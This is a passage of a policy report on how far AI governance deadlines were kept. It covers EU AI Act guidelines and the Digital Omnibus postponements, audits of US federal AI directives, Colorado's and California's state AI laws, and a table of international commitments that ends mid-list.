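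Member states did better at identifying the public bodies that protect fundamental rights, such as equality and data-protection bodies. The deadline was 2 November 2024, and all 27 states had identified theirs by June 2026. This task was much easier because it mostly meant listing bodies that already existed.

### Commission guidelines and codes of practice

The Commission missed deadlines of its own, the most important being 2 February 2026 for guidelines on which systems count as high-risk. The definition is open to dispute. For example, software that sorts job applications is generally high-risk, but the Act exempts some systems that do only minor preparatory tasks in the areas it lists as high-risk. A firm that can't tell whether its system is high-risk doesn't know whether most of the Act applies to it.

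The Commission missed its deadline for guidance on high-risk AI for the second time, saying it needed more time to work through comments from interested parties, according to Digital Watch's *Commission delays high risk AI guidance*. It had released a draft of the guidance by mid-June, when Arthur Cox's *EU AI Act* (2026) described it. If the high-risk duties had started on the original date, firms would have had the draft for only about six weeks beforehand and might not have had a final version.

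The Omnibus postponed the high-risk duties but explicitly exempted the article that requires these guidelines from the delay. The February 2026 deadline for the guidelines therefore still applies, and the Commission has missed it.

The Act also required the Commission to adopt, by the same day, a binding template for the plans that firms must write to monitor high-risk systems after selling them. The amended law requires only guidance with a voluntary template, by 2 September 2027. One reason the European Union gives is that firms can then fit the monitoring to their own organisation. The change still delays and weakens the requirement. The Commission was also due to issue guidance on reporting serious incidents by 2 August 2025, and published a draft that September.

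The delay to the code of practice for general-purpose models did less damage, because the code still came out before the duties began. The Commission treats the code as a practical substitute for standards, but it is a weaker one because following it does not create the legal presumption of compliance that following a harmonised standard does. The Omnibus also removed the Commission's power to approve the code through a formal legal act.

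Some of the supporting work is arriving before the duties it supports. More than 180 organisations had signed a separate code on transparency by the end of July 2026, days before the transparency duties started. In November the Commission published a draft template for the fundamental-rights assessments that some users of high-risk systems must carry out from December 2027. The Act sets no date for the template, but the draft came about a year ahead of the duty, a much longer lead than the Commission managed with anything for the original high-risk date.

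### The Digital Omnibus on AI

The European Commission proposed the Omnibus on 19 November 2025 as part of a wider package to simplify EU digital law, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*. The high-risk duties were due in nine months, and the Commission wanted to tie their start to the readiness of the standards. Once it decided that standards or other adequate support existed, the duties would begin six months later for the listed areas and 12 months later for regulated products. Without such a decision, they would begin on 2 December 2027 for the listed areas and 2 August 2028 for regulated products.

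Parliament and the member states' governments dropped the trigger and kept the two final dates as fixed dates. This gave firms a date they could plan for and took away the Commission's power to decide when the duties would begin. It also ruled out an earlier start, which was already unlikely. Standards were complete in one area out of ten in October 2026, so the Commission could hardly have declared the support ready much before mid-2027.

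The negotiations ran close to the original deadline. Parliament and the Council, which represents the national governments, had expected a deal in late April 2026 but disagreed about AI in products that already have their own safety laws, according to Mondaq's *Digital Omnibus on AI*. Parliament adopted its position on 16 June and the Council followed on 29 June, according to a footnote in the regulation, though the European Parliament's own timeline gives 29 May for both. Their presidents signed the regulation on 8 July, and it took effect on 27 July.

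That was six days before the high-risk duties would otherwise have applied. For eight months, a firm selling hiring software had to choose between preparing for a date that would probably move and waiting on the assumption that it would. The date did move, so firms that prepared on time spent money earlier than they needed to.

The postponement also reduces the number of systems that the duties will ever cover. High-risk systems already on the market when the duties start are exempt unless their design changes significantly afterwards. The Omnibus applies this exemption to whole product lines, so a firm that has sold one unit of a model before that date can keep selling identical units without complying. The delay therefore lets products released during the additional sixteen months qualify for the exemption. Many AI systems will probably lose it because they are updated often, but what counts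 as a significant change is open to dispute. Systems meant for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 regardless, a deadline that the Omnibus kept.

Several other changes narrow the duties themselves:

- Industrial machinery moves out of the main part of the Act. The Commission must instead write equivalent AI requirements into the separate machinery law, to apply by 2 August 2028.
- AI that serves only convenience, efficiency or non-safety quality control no longer counts as a safety component, unless its failure would endanger health or safety. Fewer products will therefore contain high-risk AI.
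- All small and medium-sized firms, and no longer just the very smallest, may use a simpler quality management system.
- A firm that decides its system is exempt from the high-risk rules has less to enter in the public EU database.

The EU maintains that none of this lowers the level of protection. For machinery, that depends on requirements the Commission has not yet written, so for now a promise of future requirements has replaced the duty.

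The Omnibus also added obligations, including a ban on AI systems that generate non-consensual sexual images or child sexual abuse material. The ban covers tools built for the purpose, as well as general image generators that predictably produce such material and lack reasonable safeguards. It applies from 2 December 2026, less than five months after the law was published, without waiting for any standard.

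The AI Office also becomes the sole supervisor of most AI systems that a company builds on its own general-purpose model, and of AI in the largest online platforms and search engines. It can inspect premises and impose daily penalties of up to 5% of a company's average daily turnover. This partly makes up for member states' delays in naming authorities, because supervision of a large developer's chatbot no longer depends on each country having one.

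Raposo (2026) argues in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem* that the changes were "more cosmetic than real" and mostly bought Brussels time. Raposo thinks the Act demands too much of high-risk systems and wanted a deeper rewrite. But someone who wants strict rules could also object that the changes mostly bought time, because the postponement did not by itself finish the standards.

The new timetable also depends on more Commission deadlines. Guidelines on how the Act fits with product-safety laws are due on 1 August 2027, legal acts that settle overlaps with those laws on 2 August, and the monitoring guidance on 2 September. National sandboxes are also due on 2 August. These dates are three to four months before the first high-risk duties begin. The classification guidelines have already slipped by more than that, so a similar delay would again leave firms without help when the duties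 start.

### The AI Liability Directive

The AI Act sets rules for firms but gives people harmed by AI little help in claiming compensation. In September 2022, the Commission proposed the AI Liability Directive to make such claims easier. Victims usually can't see how an AI system reached its output, so the directive would have let courts order firms to disclose evidence about high-risk systems. In some cases, courts could also have presumed that a firm's fault caused the harm unless the firm proved otherwise.

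In February 2025 the Commission announced that it would withdraw the proposal because it saw no prospect of agreement, and it formally did so later that year. The table excludes the proposal because neither Parliament nor the Council had adopted it, so it was never a commitment as defined here. But a planner who had tentatively included it in a timetable lost it completely, which is a worse outcome than any in the table.

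The revised Product Liability Directive, which the EU adopted in 2024, does part of what the withdrawn AI Liability Directive was meant to do. It makes producers of defective software, including AI, liable for injury and damage without the victim having to prove fault. It covers fewer kinds of harm than the withdrawn proposal would have, and does not, for example, help someone unfairly rejected by a hiring tool. Member states have until 9 December 2026 to write it into national law.

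## Were US federal directives on AI carried out on time?

US agencies carried out most of President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI close to its deadlines, after a poor record on earlier directives. President Trump then revoked the order in January 2025, less than 15 months after Biden signed it.

The US has no federal counterpart to the EU's AI Act, so most federal commitments on AI are instructions to the government itself. Some come from Congress in laws, and others come from the president in executive orders to federal agencies, which a later president can revoke. The White House Office of Management and Budget (OMB) often follows up with memos that give agencies detailed instructions.

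Two organisations have checked whether agencies followed these instructions. Stanford University's institute for human-centred AI (Stanford HAI) used public evidence. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, can also question officials and ask for internal documents. All the counts below are Stanford's except the one marked GAO.

| What the auditors checked | Evidence up to | Total | Confirmed done | Share |
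|---|---|---|---|---|
| Requirements in one law and two orders, 2019–2020 | Dec 2022 | 45 | 17 or fewer | Under 40% |
| Agency AI plans under the 2019 order | Dec 2022 | 40 | 5 | 12.5% |
| 2023 order, requirements due within 90 days | Feb 2024 | 21 | 11 | 52% |
| 2023 order, requirements due within 180 days | May 2024 | 69 | 49 | 71% |
| 2023 order, selected requirements due in March 2024 (GAO) | 2024 | 13 | 13 | 100% |
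| Compliance plans from 35 large agencies, by the deadline | Sept 2024 | 35 | 22 | 63% |
| Compliance plans from the same agencies, four weeks later | Oct 2024 | 35 | 30 | 86% |

### The directives of 2019 and 2020

Stanford HAI's *Implementation Challenges to Three Pillars of America's AI Strategy* (2022) covers the AI in Government Act of 2020 and two executive orders from Trump's first term. The researchers listed every requirement in the three texts and looked for public evidence that the government had met each one. They also checked more than 200 agencies for two documents. Roughly half or more of the agencies had failed to file an inventory of their uses of AI, and 88% of those examined had not published a plan identifying their legal powers over AI.

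Those plans depended on an OMB memo on regulating AI, which was also late. The 2019 order gave OMB until August 2019 to publish it, and agencies then had to explain how they would follow it. OMB numbers its memos by budget year, and this one, M-21-06, belongs to the 2021 budget year, which began in October 2020, so it was at least 13 months late. *Assessing the Implementation of Federal AI Leadership and Compliance Mandates* (Wang, Suzgun and colleagues, 2025) reports that only five of the 40 agencies covered had published a plan.

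In December 2023, GAO found a similar chain of delays. Congress had told OMB to issue guidance on how agencies should buy and use AI. OMB had not done so, and without the guidance agencies could not write the plans that were supposed to follow. OMB issued it in March 2024, more than three years after Congress passed the law requiring it.

In the same audit, GAO made 35 recommendations to 19 agencies. It asked 12 agencies to fully meet existing requirements, such as planning how to update their AI inventories each year. By July 2025, agencies had carried out four of the 35, according to GAO's *Artificial Intelligence* (2025). Many of the recommendations concerned legal duties that were already overdue, although the recommendations are not dated promises.

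### The 2023 executive order

Biden signed Executive Order 14110 on 30 October 2023. Stanford HAI's *By the Numbers* (2023) counts 150 requirements in it for more than 50 federal bodies. About 108 of them (72%) had a deadline, and 94% of those deadlines fell within a year. The share with a deadline was highest in the safety section, at 90%, compared with 50% in the sections on workers and privacy.

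The deadlines probably helped. In the earlier directives, as with the Dodd-Frank rules, requirements with deadlines did better than those without. For the directives, Stanford could confirm that a considerably higher share of the requirements with deadlines had been carried out, though part of that gap may arise only because dated tasks are easier for outsiders to check.

The White House reported after 90 days that agencies had completed every requirement then due. Stanford HAI's *Transparency of AI EO Implementation* (2024) checked that claim. The researchers marked a requirement as implemented only if they found sufficient evidence beyond the White House's own fact sheet. They marked it as in progress if the work was partial, if its extent was unclear, or if the task had no natural end. Of the 21 requirements due, they confirmed 11 as implemented, marked eight as in progress, and could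 not confirm the other two.

Stanford also calls this a 90% success rate, counting the eight requirements in progress along with the 11 completed ones. That is a generous measure of how much work was finished.

On 29 April 2024, the White House's *Biden-Harris Administration Announces Key AI Actions* (2024) also reported that agencies had met all of the 180-day requirements. In *Tracking U.S. Executive Action on AI*, Stanford HAI could confirm 49 of the 69 requirements that had come due by then.

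The next big deadline was 26 July 2024, 270 days after the order. That day the Commerce Department released guidance on managing the risks of generative AI, writing AI software securely, and red-teaming (deliberately trying to make a model misbehave). Inside Global Tech's *Federal Agencies Continue Implementation of AI Executive Order* (2024) reported that the White House stressed these documents were on time. Axios' *Biden administration hits AI executive order deadlines* (2024) adds that the Energy Department had expanded its facilities for testing AI, and that more than 80 research teams had won access to computing and other AI resources. Stanford last updated its tracker in June, so it did not check the 270-day claims.

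### What public evidence can miss

An agency may have met a requirement without Stanford being able to confirm it, because some of the work was sensitive. For instance, agencies had to assess the risks of using AI in critical infrastructure, and the Department of Homeland Security published few details. Even a list of the agencies that had not finished could have exposed a weakness.

There was little public evidence of other work, though there was no obvious security reason to keep it secret. The White House said that the Transportation Department had set up a working group on AI, but Stanford found no other evidence that it existed. Some agencies had not updated their AI web pages in years.

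The "in progress" label also covers tasks that an agency had started on time but that have no end point. The order required the Commerce Department to make developers of the most powerful models report on their training runs, their security and the results of their safety tests. The requirement applied at first to any model trained with more than 10<sup>26</sup> computing operations. The White House listed it as done in January 2024. Stanford HAI marked it as in progress in its tracker, partly because Commerce had not said which companies had to report and partly because collecting reports is a continuing job.

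Public evidence can also make the record look better than it was. Stanford's checks ran past the deadlines, by 11 days in the first case and about five weeks in the second, so some of the work it confirmed may have been late. Completing a task can also have little effect. The order required Commerce to propose a rule under which US cloud companies would report foreign customers who train powerful models. Commerce did so, and the White House counted the task as complete, but companies don't have to follow a rule that has only been proposed.

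The true share for the first 180 days is therefore probably between Stanford's 71% and the White House's 100%. GAO found that all 13 requirements it selected were fully implemented, which suggests a figure towards the upper end. However, those requirements covered management and hiring, so the result is weak evidence about harder work such as testing models for dangerous abilities.

### The agency compliance plans

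The clearest evidence on punctuality comes from OMB memo M-24-10, which applied to many agencies at once. Issued in March 2024, the memo covered how agencies should govern their own use of AI. Each agency had to name a chief AI officer within 60 days. Within 180 days, by 24 September, each also had to publish either a plan to comply with the memo or a statement that it did not use the kinds of AI covered.

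Wang and colleagues looked for these documents on agency websites up to 20 October. They separated the 24 major agencies, which include the main government departments, from 11 other large ones.

| Group | Agencies | On time | A few weeks late | Nothing found by 20 October |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Major agencies | 24 | 19 | 5 | 0 |
| Other large agencies | 11 | 3 | 3 | 5 |
| **Total** | **35** | **22** | **8** | **5** |

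Of 35 agencies, 22 (63%) met the deadline and 30 (86%) had published within four weeks of it. Most of the late agencies were only slightly late, whereas many Dodd-Frank rules were years late.

Among the major agencies, 79% were on time, compared with 27% of the others. Smaller agencies did worse than the 86% figure suggests. If a department's plan covers the bureaus inside it, 86 agencies owed a document and 55 had published one. Excluding the 35 large agencies, only 25 of the remaining 51 (49%) had published anything. Several agencies blamed a lack of money and staff for their wider difficulties with AI, and the Commerce Department called AI governance a "broadly unfunded" requirement.

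Agencies did somewhat better at naming chief AI officers. All 24 major agencies met the deadline, and nine of the other 11 had disclosed an appointment by October. The requirement was easy to meet because an agency could add the title to an existing official's job. Of the 80 officers Wang and colleagues could identify across the government, 71 also held another senior post.

Many of the plans also lacked detail. Of the 42 agencies that published a full plan, 25 reported internal guidance on generative AI, but only 14 described safeguards for it and nine explained how those safeguards worked. OMB had not required every plan to cover these points, so the omissions don't count as dilution. Even so, a published plan usually didn't mean that an agency had working safeguards.

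The 63% is higher than the 46.0% of direct mandates from Congress that agencies met in Atherley's count of rulemaking deadlines. But public consultation and the risk of industry lawsuits slow down federal rules, and an agency can write an internal plan without either. The 46.0% is therefore a better guide to how long it would take to regulate AI companies.

### Revocation in January 2025

Stanford HAI released the audit of compliance plans on 17 January 2025. Three days later Trump took office and revoked Executive Order 14110. Stanford had noted in November 2023 that the order's short deadlines might be meant to get as much as possible done before a change of president.

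About 100 of the order's 108 deadlines fell within its first year, so only a handful remained when it was revoked. The order would therefore still score well on a tally of deadlines. The revocation mattered much more for continuing duties. It ended the Commerce Department's instruction to collect safety-test results from AI developers, although the Defense Production Act, the law Biden had used for this, remained in force. A planner who saw the requirement marked as done in 2024 and assumed that reports would still be arriving in 2026 would have relied on a duty that no longer existed.

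Several products of the order survived in some form:

- **Chief AI officers.** OMB replaced M-24-10 with a new memo, M-25-21, in April 2025. Agencies must still have a chief AI officer, according to GAO.
- **Inventories of AI use.** These began with Trump's own 2020 order, and Congress wrote them into law in 2022, so they did not depend on Biden's order.
- **The AI Safety Institute.** The Commerce Department had created this body to help carry out the order by developing tests and standards for AI models. In June 2025 the department renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, in a statement that Longterm Wiki lists.
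- **Guidance on buying AI.** OMB replaced a September 2024 memo on this subject with a new one, M-25-22.

Most of these either had a basis in law or served a purpose that the new administration shared. The compliance plans did worse, since they explained how agencies would follow a memo that OMB replaced about six months after the plans were due. Agencies then had until 30 September 2025 to publish new AI strategies.

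### Federal deadlines since 2025

The Trump administration has set itself fewer tasks with deadlines. Its AI Action Plan of July 2025 identifies more than 90 federal actions to take "in the coming months", according to InfoQ's *The White House Releases National AI Strategy* (2025). GAO describes them as recommendations, and most are not in the count because they have no deadline.

The first two commitments in the table have deadlines set by Executive Order 14179, which Trump signed on 23 January 2025. The order gave OMB 60 days to revise Biden's memos and White House advisers 180 days to write the action plan.

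| Commitment | Due | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| OMB revises two Biden-era memos | 24 March 2025 | Issued in April, at least a week late |
| Advisers submit an AI action plan to the president | 22 July 2025 | White House published it on 23 July |
| Agencies publish AI strategies | 30 September 2025 | No official count |
| OMB issues guidance on buying "unbiased" AI models | 20 November 2025 | Issued on 11 December, three weeks late |
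| Leading AI developers hire outside safety auditors | 31 December 2026 | Not yet due |

The delays are short, like those of the compliance plans, but there are too few cases to estimate a rate. Most of the cases are also documents that the White House wrote for its own use, which its staff could finish without anyone else's agreement.

No official audit seems to have tested whether agencies met the later deadlines. GAO's 2025 report lists 94 current government-wide requirements from five laws, six executive orders and three OMB memos. GAO did not check compliance with them, and it published the report three weeks before the AI strategies were due. OMB officials declined to meet GAO for the review. In a later audit of how agencies buy AI, GAO asked four of them to collect lessons from past purchases more systematically, but it did not examine deadlines.

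The last row of the table is unusual because it applies to companies. In October 2026 the White House unveiled a Super Intelligence Force under Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence (Hashim and Irwin, 2026, *Democrats prepare to battle over AI regulation*). By early December it had given developers of the most advanced models until the end of the year to hire external safety auditors (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026, *The strongest AI bills yet*). Hiring an auditor would meet that deadline, though the audit itself would come later.

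### Frontier AI bills in Congress

Congress could give such requirements a firmer basis, but it has not passed a law regulating frontier AI (the most capable models). On 23 July 2026, Republican representatives Jay Obernolte and Scott Franklin proposed the FRONTIER Act with Democratic support. The bill would have required large developers to publish risk-management frameworks, undergo independent audits and report serious incidents, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026).

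Eleven AI bills cleared committee in the summer of 2026, but none had reached the House floor by 17 September (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*).

As of 4 December 2026 there were three main proposals, and none was law. Hashim and colleagues report that all three would set up a new regulator in the Commerce Department, have it evaluate advanced models and let the government block dangerous ones. None would override stronger state laws. They differ in how much they would demand of developers:

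- The revised FRONTIER Act, from the Democratic representative Lori Trahan, is the least prescriptive. It sets no binding federal safety standards.
- The MONITOR Act, from the Democratic senator Adam Schiff, would require developers to get approval before releasing an advanced model. Hashim and colleagues note that this would in effect formalise what the Trump administration already does.
- The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft with one Republican backer, would place government evaluators inside AI companies and make developers liable for some of the harm their models cause. The government could also limit how fast models' capabilities grow.

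None of these proposals counts as a commitment yet. This Congress ends on 3 January 2027, and sponsors would have to reintroduce any bill it has not passed by then.

Most of the SAFE AI Act's measures would start 18 months after the president signed it, so even if the next Congress passed it quickly and he signed it in June 2027, they would not begin until December 2028. The new regulator would have to hire staff and design its evaluations in that time. If it also had to write formal rules by a set date, its chance of finishing on time would be a little under half, based on Atherley's figures.

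## What happened to AI laws passed by US states?

State AI laws have a mixed record. Colorado postponed the country's first comprehensive AI law by 11 months and dropped its most demanding requirements before anyone had enforced them. California's law on frontier models took effect on the date set in the bill, three months after the governor signed it. Unlike most of the federal directives, these laws bind companies.

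### Colorado's two postponements

In May 2024 Governor Jared Polis signed Colorado's *Senate Bill 24-205* (2024). It covered AI used in "consequential decisions", which have a major effect on whether, or on what terms, someone gets a job, a home, a loan, insurance, schooling, health care, legal help or an essential government service. Its duties on developers of these systems and on deployers (the firms that use them) were due to start on 1 February 2026.

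Polis signed the law with reservations and asked legislators to revisit it before it took effect, according to Consumer Finance Monitor (2026). They failed to agree in their regular 2025 session, and in a special session that August they agreed only on a later start date. They introduced the bill on 25 August, and Polis signed it on 28 August (Plural Policy, *SB 25B-004*, 2025). The bill is still titled "Increase Transparency for Algorithmic Systems", but it delays the law to 30 June 2026, according to a note by the legislature's nonpartisan staff (Armstrong, *SB 25B-004*, 2025).

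A working group of legislators, state officials and others then spent the winter on a rewrite. It published a proposal in March 2026 that its members thought needed more work. After two years of failed attempts, legislators introduced a replacement bill on 1 May. The Senate passed it 34 to 1 and the House 57 to 6, and Polis signed it on 14 May, according to the Colorado General Assembly's *Automated Decision-Making Technology* (2026).

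The new duties start on 1 January 2027. The Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* (2026) repeals the old law on the same day and leaves its start date unchanged, so on paper the 2024 duties seem to have begun on 30 June 2026 and to run for six months. But nobody was going to enforce them. Attorney General Phil Weiser had confirmed that he would not do so that summer, according to the law firm Lowenstein Sandler, and a court order also prevented him from doing so. *A view from DC* (Zweifel-Keegan, 2026) calls the 2024 act "never implemented". That description is more accurate, but someone who tracked only application dates could record the law as having started five months late and at full strength.

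### Old and new duties in Colorado

Some of the 2024 duties now start later, and others have gone.

| Duty | 2024 law | 2026 law | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prevent discrimination by AI | Developers and deployers must take reasonable care | No such duty | Withdrawal |
| Risk-management programme | Required of deployers | Not required | Withdrawal |
| Impact assessments and annual reviews | Required of deployers | Not required | Withdrawal |
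| Reports to the attorney general | Required | Not required | Withdrawal |
| Public summary of the systems in use | Required of deployers | Not required | Withdrawal |
| Developer's documentation for deployers | Required, including tests for discrimination | Required, without those tests | Delay, dilution |
| Notice before a decision | Required | Required, but a prominent public notice is enough | Delay, dilution |
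| Explanation after an adverse decision | Required, with the main reasons | Required within 30 days, with the technology's role | Delay, some changes |
| Correction of wrong personal data | Required | Required | Delay |
| Human review of an adverse decision | Required where technically feasible | Required where commercially reasonable | Delay, some changes |
| Keeping records for three years | Required | Required | Delay |

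The 11-month delay therefore describes only six of the eleven duties. The other five have no new date.

Most of the withdrawn duties were meant to prevent harm. Under the 2024 law, an employer that used software to rank job applicants would have had to check whether it treated some groups unfairly. The new law lets a rejected applicant find out that software played a part, correct wrong data and ask for a person to review the decision. Ordinary anti-discrimination law still applies to the employer, but the applicant would have to suspect discrimination before using it. EPIC's *Colorado Legislature Again Amends Landmark AI Law* (2026), from a privacy campaign group, lists the duty of care, the risk programmes, the impact assessments and the reports among the important protections that legislators removed.

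The new law is stronger in places. It specifies that a human reviewer must have the authority to overturn the decision, must look at the underlying evidence and must not simply default to the software's output. It voids contract terms that shift a developer's or deployer's liability for its own discrimination to someone else. It also requires the attorney general to write detailed rules, which the 2024 law left optional.

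Commentators disagree about whether the new law covers more firms or fewer. Consumer Finance Monitor, which writes for lenders, reports that the law ends the conditional exemptions for some federally regulated firms, while EPIC complains that many likely users of these tools are exempt. The law's text partly supports both accounts. It covers lenders, although a notice they already send under federal credit law can satisfy the new disclosure duties. Health-care providers in Colorado are largely exempt except when they hire staff. Medical devices that the FDA oversees are also largely exempt, and the new law drops legal services from the list of covered decisions.

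The EU went less far, because its postponed high-risk duties still require developers to manage risks before selling a system.

### The xAI lawsuit and the enforcement stay

The new law will probably start on 1 January 2027, but enforcement may not begin until months later.

On 9 April 2026 xAI, which develops the Grok models, sued Weiser in federal court to block the 2024 law. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *xAI v. Weiser*, xAI argued that the law would force developers to promote the state's views on subjects such as racial justice. It also objected that the law exempted discrimination meant to increase diversity. The US Justice Department joined the case on xAI's side on 24 April, and all three parties asked the court that day to pause the case.

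The court agreed three days later. *Minute Order* (Chung, 2026) barred Weiser from enforcing the law, or opening an investigation, over any violation that occurs up to 14 days after the court rules on xAI's request for an injunction. xAI does not have to make that request until 28 days after Weiser adopts final rules. The order also covers any law that replaced the 2024 act in the same legislative session, which appears to include the new one.

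Suppose Weiser adopts the rules on 1 January 2027. xAI then has until 29 January to file. If the court rules on 1 April, Weiser can act only on violations from 16 April onwards. Until 2030, he must also give most firms 60 days to fix a problem before he sues, unless they broke the law knowingly or repeatedly. A typical first lawsuit therefore could not come before mid-June. If the rules are late, the later dates could slip too.

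*DOJ Joins xAI in Lawsuit Challenging Colorado AI Act*, by the law firm Jenner & Block, describes the agreement as one not to enforce the law against xAI. The order's wording does not limit it to xAI, and Bloomberg Government's *Colorado AI Bias Law Paused as Musk's xAI Seeks Injunction* (2026) treats the pause as general.

The docket listed no injunction request as of 16 November 2026. There may never be one. EPIC points out that the new law drops many of the provisions xAI attacked, so some or all of xAI's claims may be moot. The pause would presumably end if the court dismissed the case.

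xAI did worse in Minnesota, where the state contested its request. Minnesota had banned AI tools that generate realistic nude images of people, with penalties of $500,000 per violation. xAI sued on 27 July 2026, five days before the ban was due to start. According to AI Challenge Watch's *X.AI LLC v. Ellison*, the court refused to block the law, mainly because the company had waited nearly three months after the governor signed it. The ban took effect on 1 August, on schedule, and xAI has appealed.

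### Colorado's unfinished rules

Colorado Attorney General Phil Weiser must adopt rules on explanations, corrections and human review by 1 January 2027, the same day firms' duties under the state's AI law begin. He could therefore meet his deadline and still leave firms no time to prepare.

According to the Colorado Attorney General's *Colorado Automated Decision-Making Technology & Chatbot Safety Rulemaking* page, his office took informal comments until 13 July, filed draft rules on 11 August and promised a revised draft by 23 September. The revised draft is dated 6 October, 13 days after the promised date. The public hearing went ahead on 26 October, and EPIC asked there for stronger rules.

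Business groups asked for more time. Crenshaw (2026) wrote *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act* for the US Chamber of Commerce, the largest American business lobby. He wanted the duties in the rules to start at least 12 months after the final version, or failing that, a grace period or a staged start. The October draft kept the start date of 1 January 2027. In a cover letter, Weiser's office offered only to concentrate on "egregious and intentional violations" while firms adjust. Crenshaw is right to object that this statement does not bind the office later, but it also means that residents cannot count on enforcement from January.

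The legislature set aside only $46,190 for the attorney general's work in the first year, assuming he would need 0.4 of one full-time employee.

### Frontier laws in California and New York

California's Senate Bill 53 took effect as planned on 1 January 2026, after Governor Gavin Newsom signed it on 29 September 2025. It applies to developers of models trained with more than 10<sup>26</sup> computing operations, the same threshold as in Biden's executive order. Those with annual revenue above $500 million have the heaviest duties. They must publish and follow a frontier safety framework, and release a report with each new frontier model. Developers must also tell the state about critical safety incidents within 15 days, or within 24 hours if lives are in immediate danger.

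From that day, the state's attorney general could seek fines of up to $1 million per violation, whereas the EU's AI Office had to wait a year for its powers over similar models. SB 53 was also easier to carry out on time than Colorado's law. Most of the largest developers had already published frameworks, and the law lets each company write its own, so nobody had to finish a technical standard first. Newsom's 2024 veto of a stricter bill, SB 1047, does not count as slippage because that bill never became law.

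New York's RAISE Act is harder to classify. The bill that legislators passed in June 2025 was to take effect 90 days after it was signed. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it that December, after legislators had agreed to amend it. The amendments moved the start to 1 January 2027, about nine months later than the signed text implied. They also weakened the law by dropping a ban on releasing models that pose an unreasonable risk of critical harm and by cutting the maximum fine for a first violation from $10 million to $1 million. The amended law is close to SB 53, but it requires incident reports within 72 hours and creates a new office to oversee developers.

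The RAISE Act counts as delayed only if March 2026 is treated as the date first promised. Hochul and the legislature had agreed on a later date by the time she signed it, so few companies can have prepared for March. The Act was more clearly weakened, because legislators had voted for a stronger text.

### California's labelling and automated-decision rules

California postponed its AI transparency law, Senate Bill 942. The law requires companies with popular image, video and audio generators to offer a free detection tool and embed hidden marks in what their systems produce. Governor Gavin Newsom signed it in September 2024 with a start date of 1 January 2026. In October 2025, less than three months before that date, he signed an amendment that delayed the start by seven months, to 2 August 2026. The new date matched the original start date of the EU's marking rules, though the EU later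 postponed part of those rules. The amendment also added duties for large online platforms from 2027 and for camera makers from 2028.

The state's rules on automated decisions took years to write but have kept their start date. A 2020 ballot measure required a new privacy agency to adopt regulations on several subjects, including automated decisions, by 1 July 2022. The agency completed the automated-decision rules in September 2025, more than three years late. Until then, the privacy law contained essentially a placeholder, as Zweifel-Keegan puts it. The finished rules gave businesses until 1 January 2027 to comply, and that date had not changed as of late November 2026.

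California's rules cover fewer systems than Colorado's law because they apply only where software substantially replaces a human decision, while Colorado's also covers software that helps a person decide. But California often lets people opt out of an automated decision in advance.

### Federal attempts to override state laws

Congress can pass a law that overrides state laws on the same subject, which is called preemption. In 2025 Republicans in Congress tried to bar states from regulating AI for ten years. EPIC notes that 40 state attorneys general opposed the idea, including Colorado's Phil Weiser, while Colorado's governor, Jared Polis, supported it. That July the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the measure from a budget bill. The main frontier AI bills now before Congress would leave stronger state laws in place.

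In December 2025, President Trump instead ordered the Justice Department to set up an AI Litigation Task Force to challenge state AI laws in court, as Jenner & Block explains. An executive order cannot cancel a state law by itself, so the task force has to persuade judges. The Colorado case was the federal government's first attempt to invalidate a state AI law under that order, according to the National Law Review.

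The administration was still criticizing Colorado's ban on algorithmic discrimination two months after Polis signed the law repealing it. In *Trump administration targets state AI laws over ideology*, Sequeira (2026) reported in July on a federal proposal that singled out the ban.

Federal pressure has not directly changed a start date in any of the laws described here. State legislators made each change, and the timing in Colorado suggests that federal pressure was not the main cause there. Polis had wanted a rewrite since 2024, the first delay came more than three months before Trump's order, and the working group published its proposal three weeks before xAI sued. The lawsuit may have hurried legislators in May, but its clearest effect is on enforcement, because Weiser agreed to the pause within hours of the Justice Department joining the case.

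### State laws by outcome

The table covers the main laws discussed above: the two frontier laws, the broadest laws on automated decisions and AI labelling, and the Minnesota ban, which a company tried to stop. It shows only start dates, so it leaves out California's late work on its automated-decision rules.

| Law | First start date | What happened | Slippage |
|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53, frontier models | 1 Jan 2026 | Started on time | None |
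| Minnesota ban on AI nude images | 1 Aug 2026 | Started on time | None |
| California SB 942, AI labelling | 1 Jan 2026 | Moved to 2 Aug 2026 | Delay |
| Colorado SB 24-205, AI decisions | 1 Feb 2026 | Moved to 30 June 2026, then replaced | Delay, dilution, part withdrawn |
| New York RAISE Act, frontier models | March 2026 | Moved to 1 Jan 2027 | Delay, dilution |
| Colorado SB 26-189, AI decisions | 1 Jan 2027 | Date unchanged, enforcement paused | Not due |
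| California automated-decision rules | 1 Jan 2027 | Date unchanged | Not due |

Of the five state AI laws whose original start dates have passed, two took effect on time. The count is two of four if the RAISE Act's original start date is taken to be the one agreed before signing.

This non-random sample probably understates how often states start AI laws on time, because lawyers and reporters write most about laws that legislators postpone or companies challenge. Narrower laws, such as those on companion chatbots, attract less attention. *What 12 State 'Companion Bot' Laws Demand of AI Providers* (Tobey, Carr and Atleson, 2026) compares 12 of them. Three, in New York, California and Hawaii, were in effect by September 2026, and the other nine start in 2027. If those three started on their original dates, adding them would raise the on-time share from two of five to five of eight.

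## Have other countries and international bodies kept their AI timetables?

Outside the EU and the US, governments and international bodies have met about a third of their best-known dated promises on AI. AI rules in China and South Korea took effect on schedule. Promised bills and joint international projects mostly came late or not at all.

| Promise | First date | What happened | Slippage |
|---|---|---|---|
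| China: labels on AI-generated content | 1 Sept 2025 | Started on time | None |
| South Korea: duties under the AI Basic Act | 22 Jan 2026 | Started on time | None |
| South Korea: fines under the same act | 22 Jan 2026 | Suspended for at least a year | Delay |
| UK: bill on the most powerful AI models | Nov 2025 | No bill, and a minister rejected the idea in Dec 2026 | Non-performance, then withdrawal |
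| China: draft of a general AI law | 2023 | Still planned in 2024, off the list in 2025 | Delay, then withdrawal |
| Bletchley summit: scientific report on AI risks | Before the next summit | Interim version out four days before it | None |
| Bletchley summit: follow-up in South Korea | 2 May 2024 | Held on 21 May 2024 | Delay |
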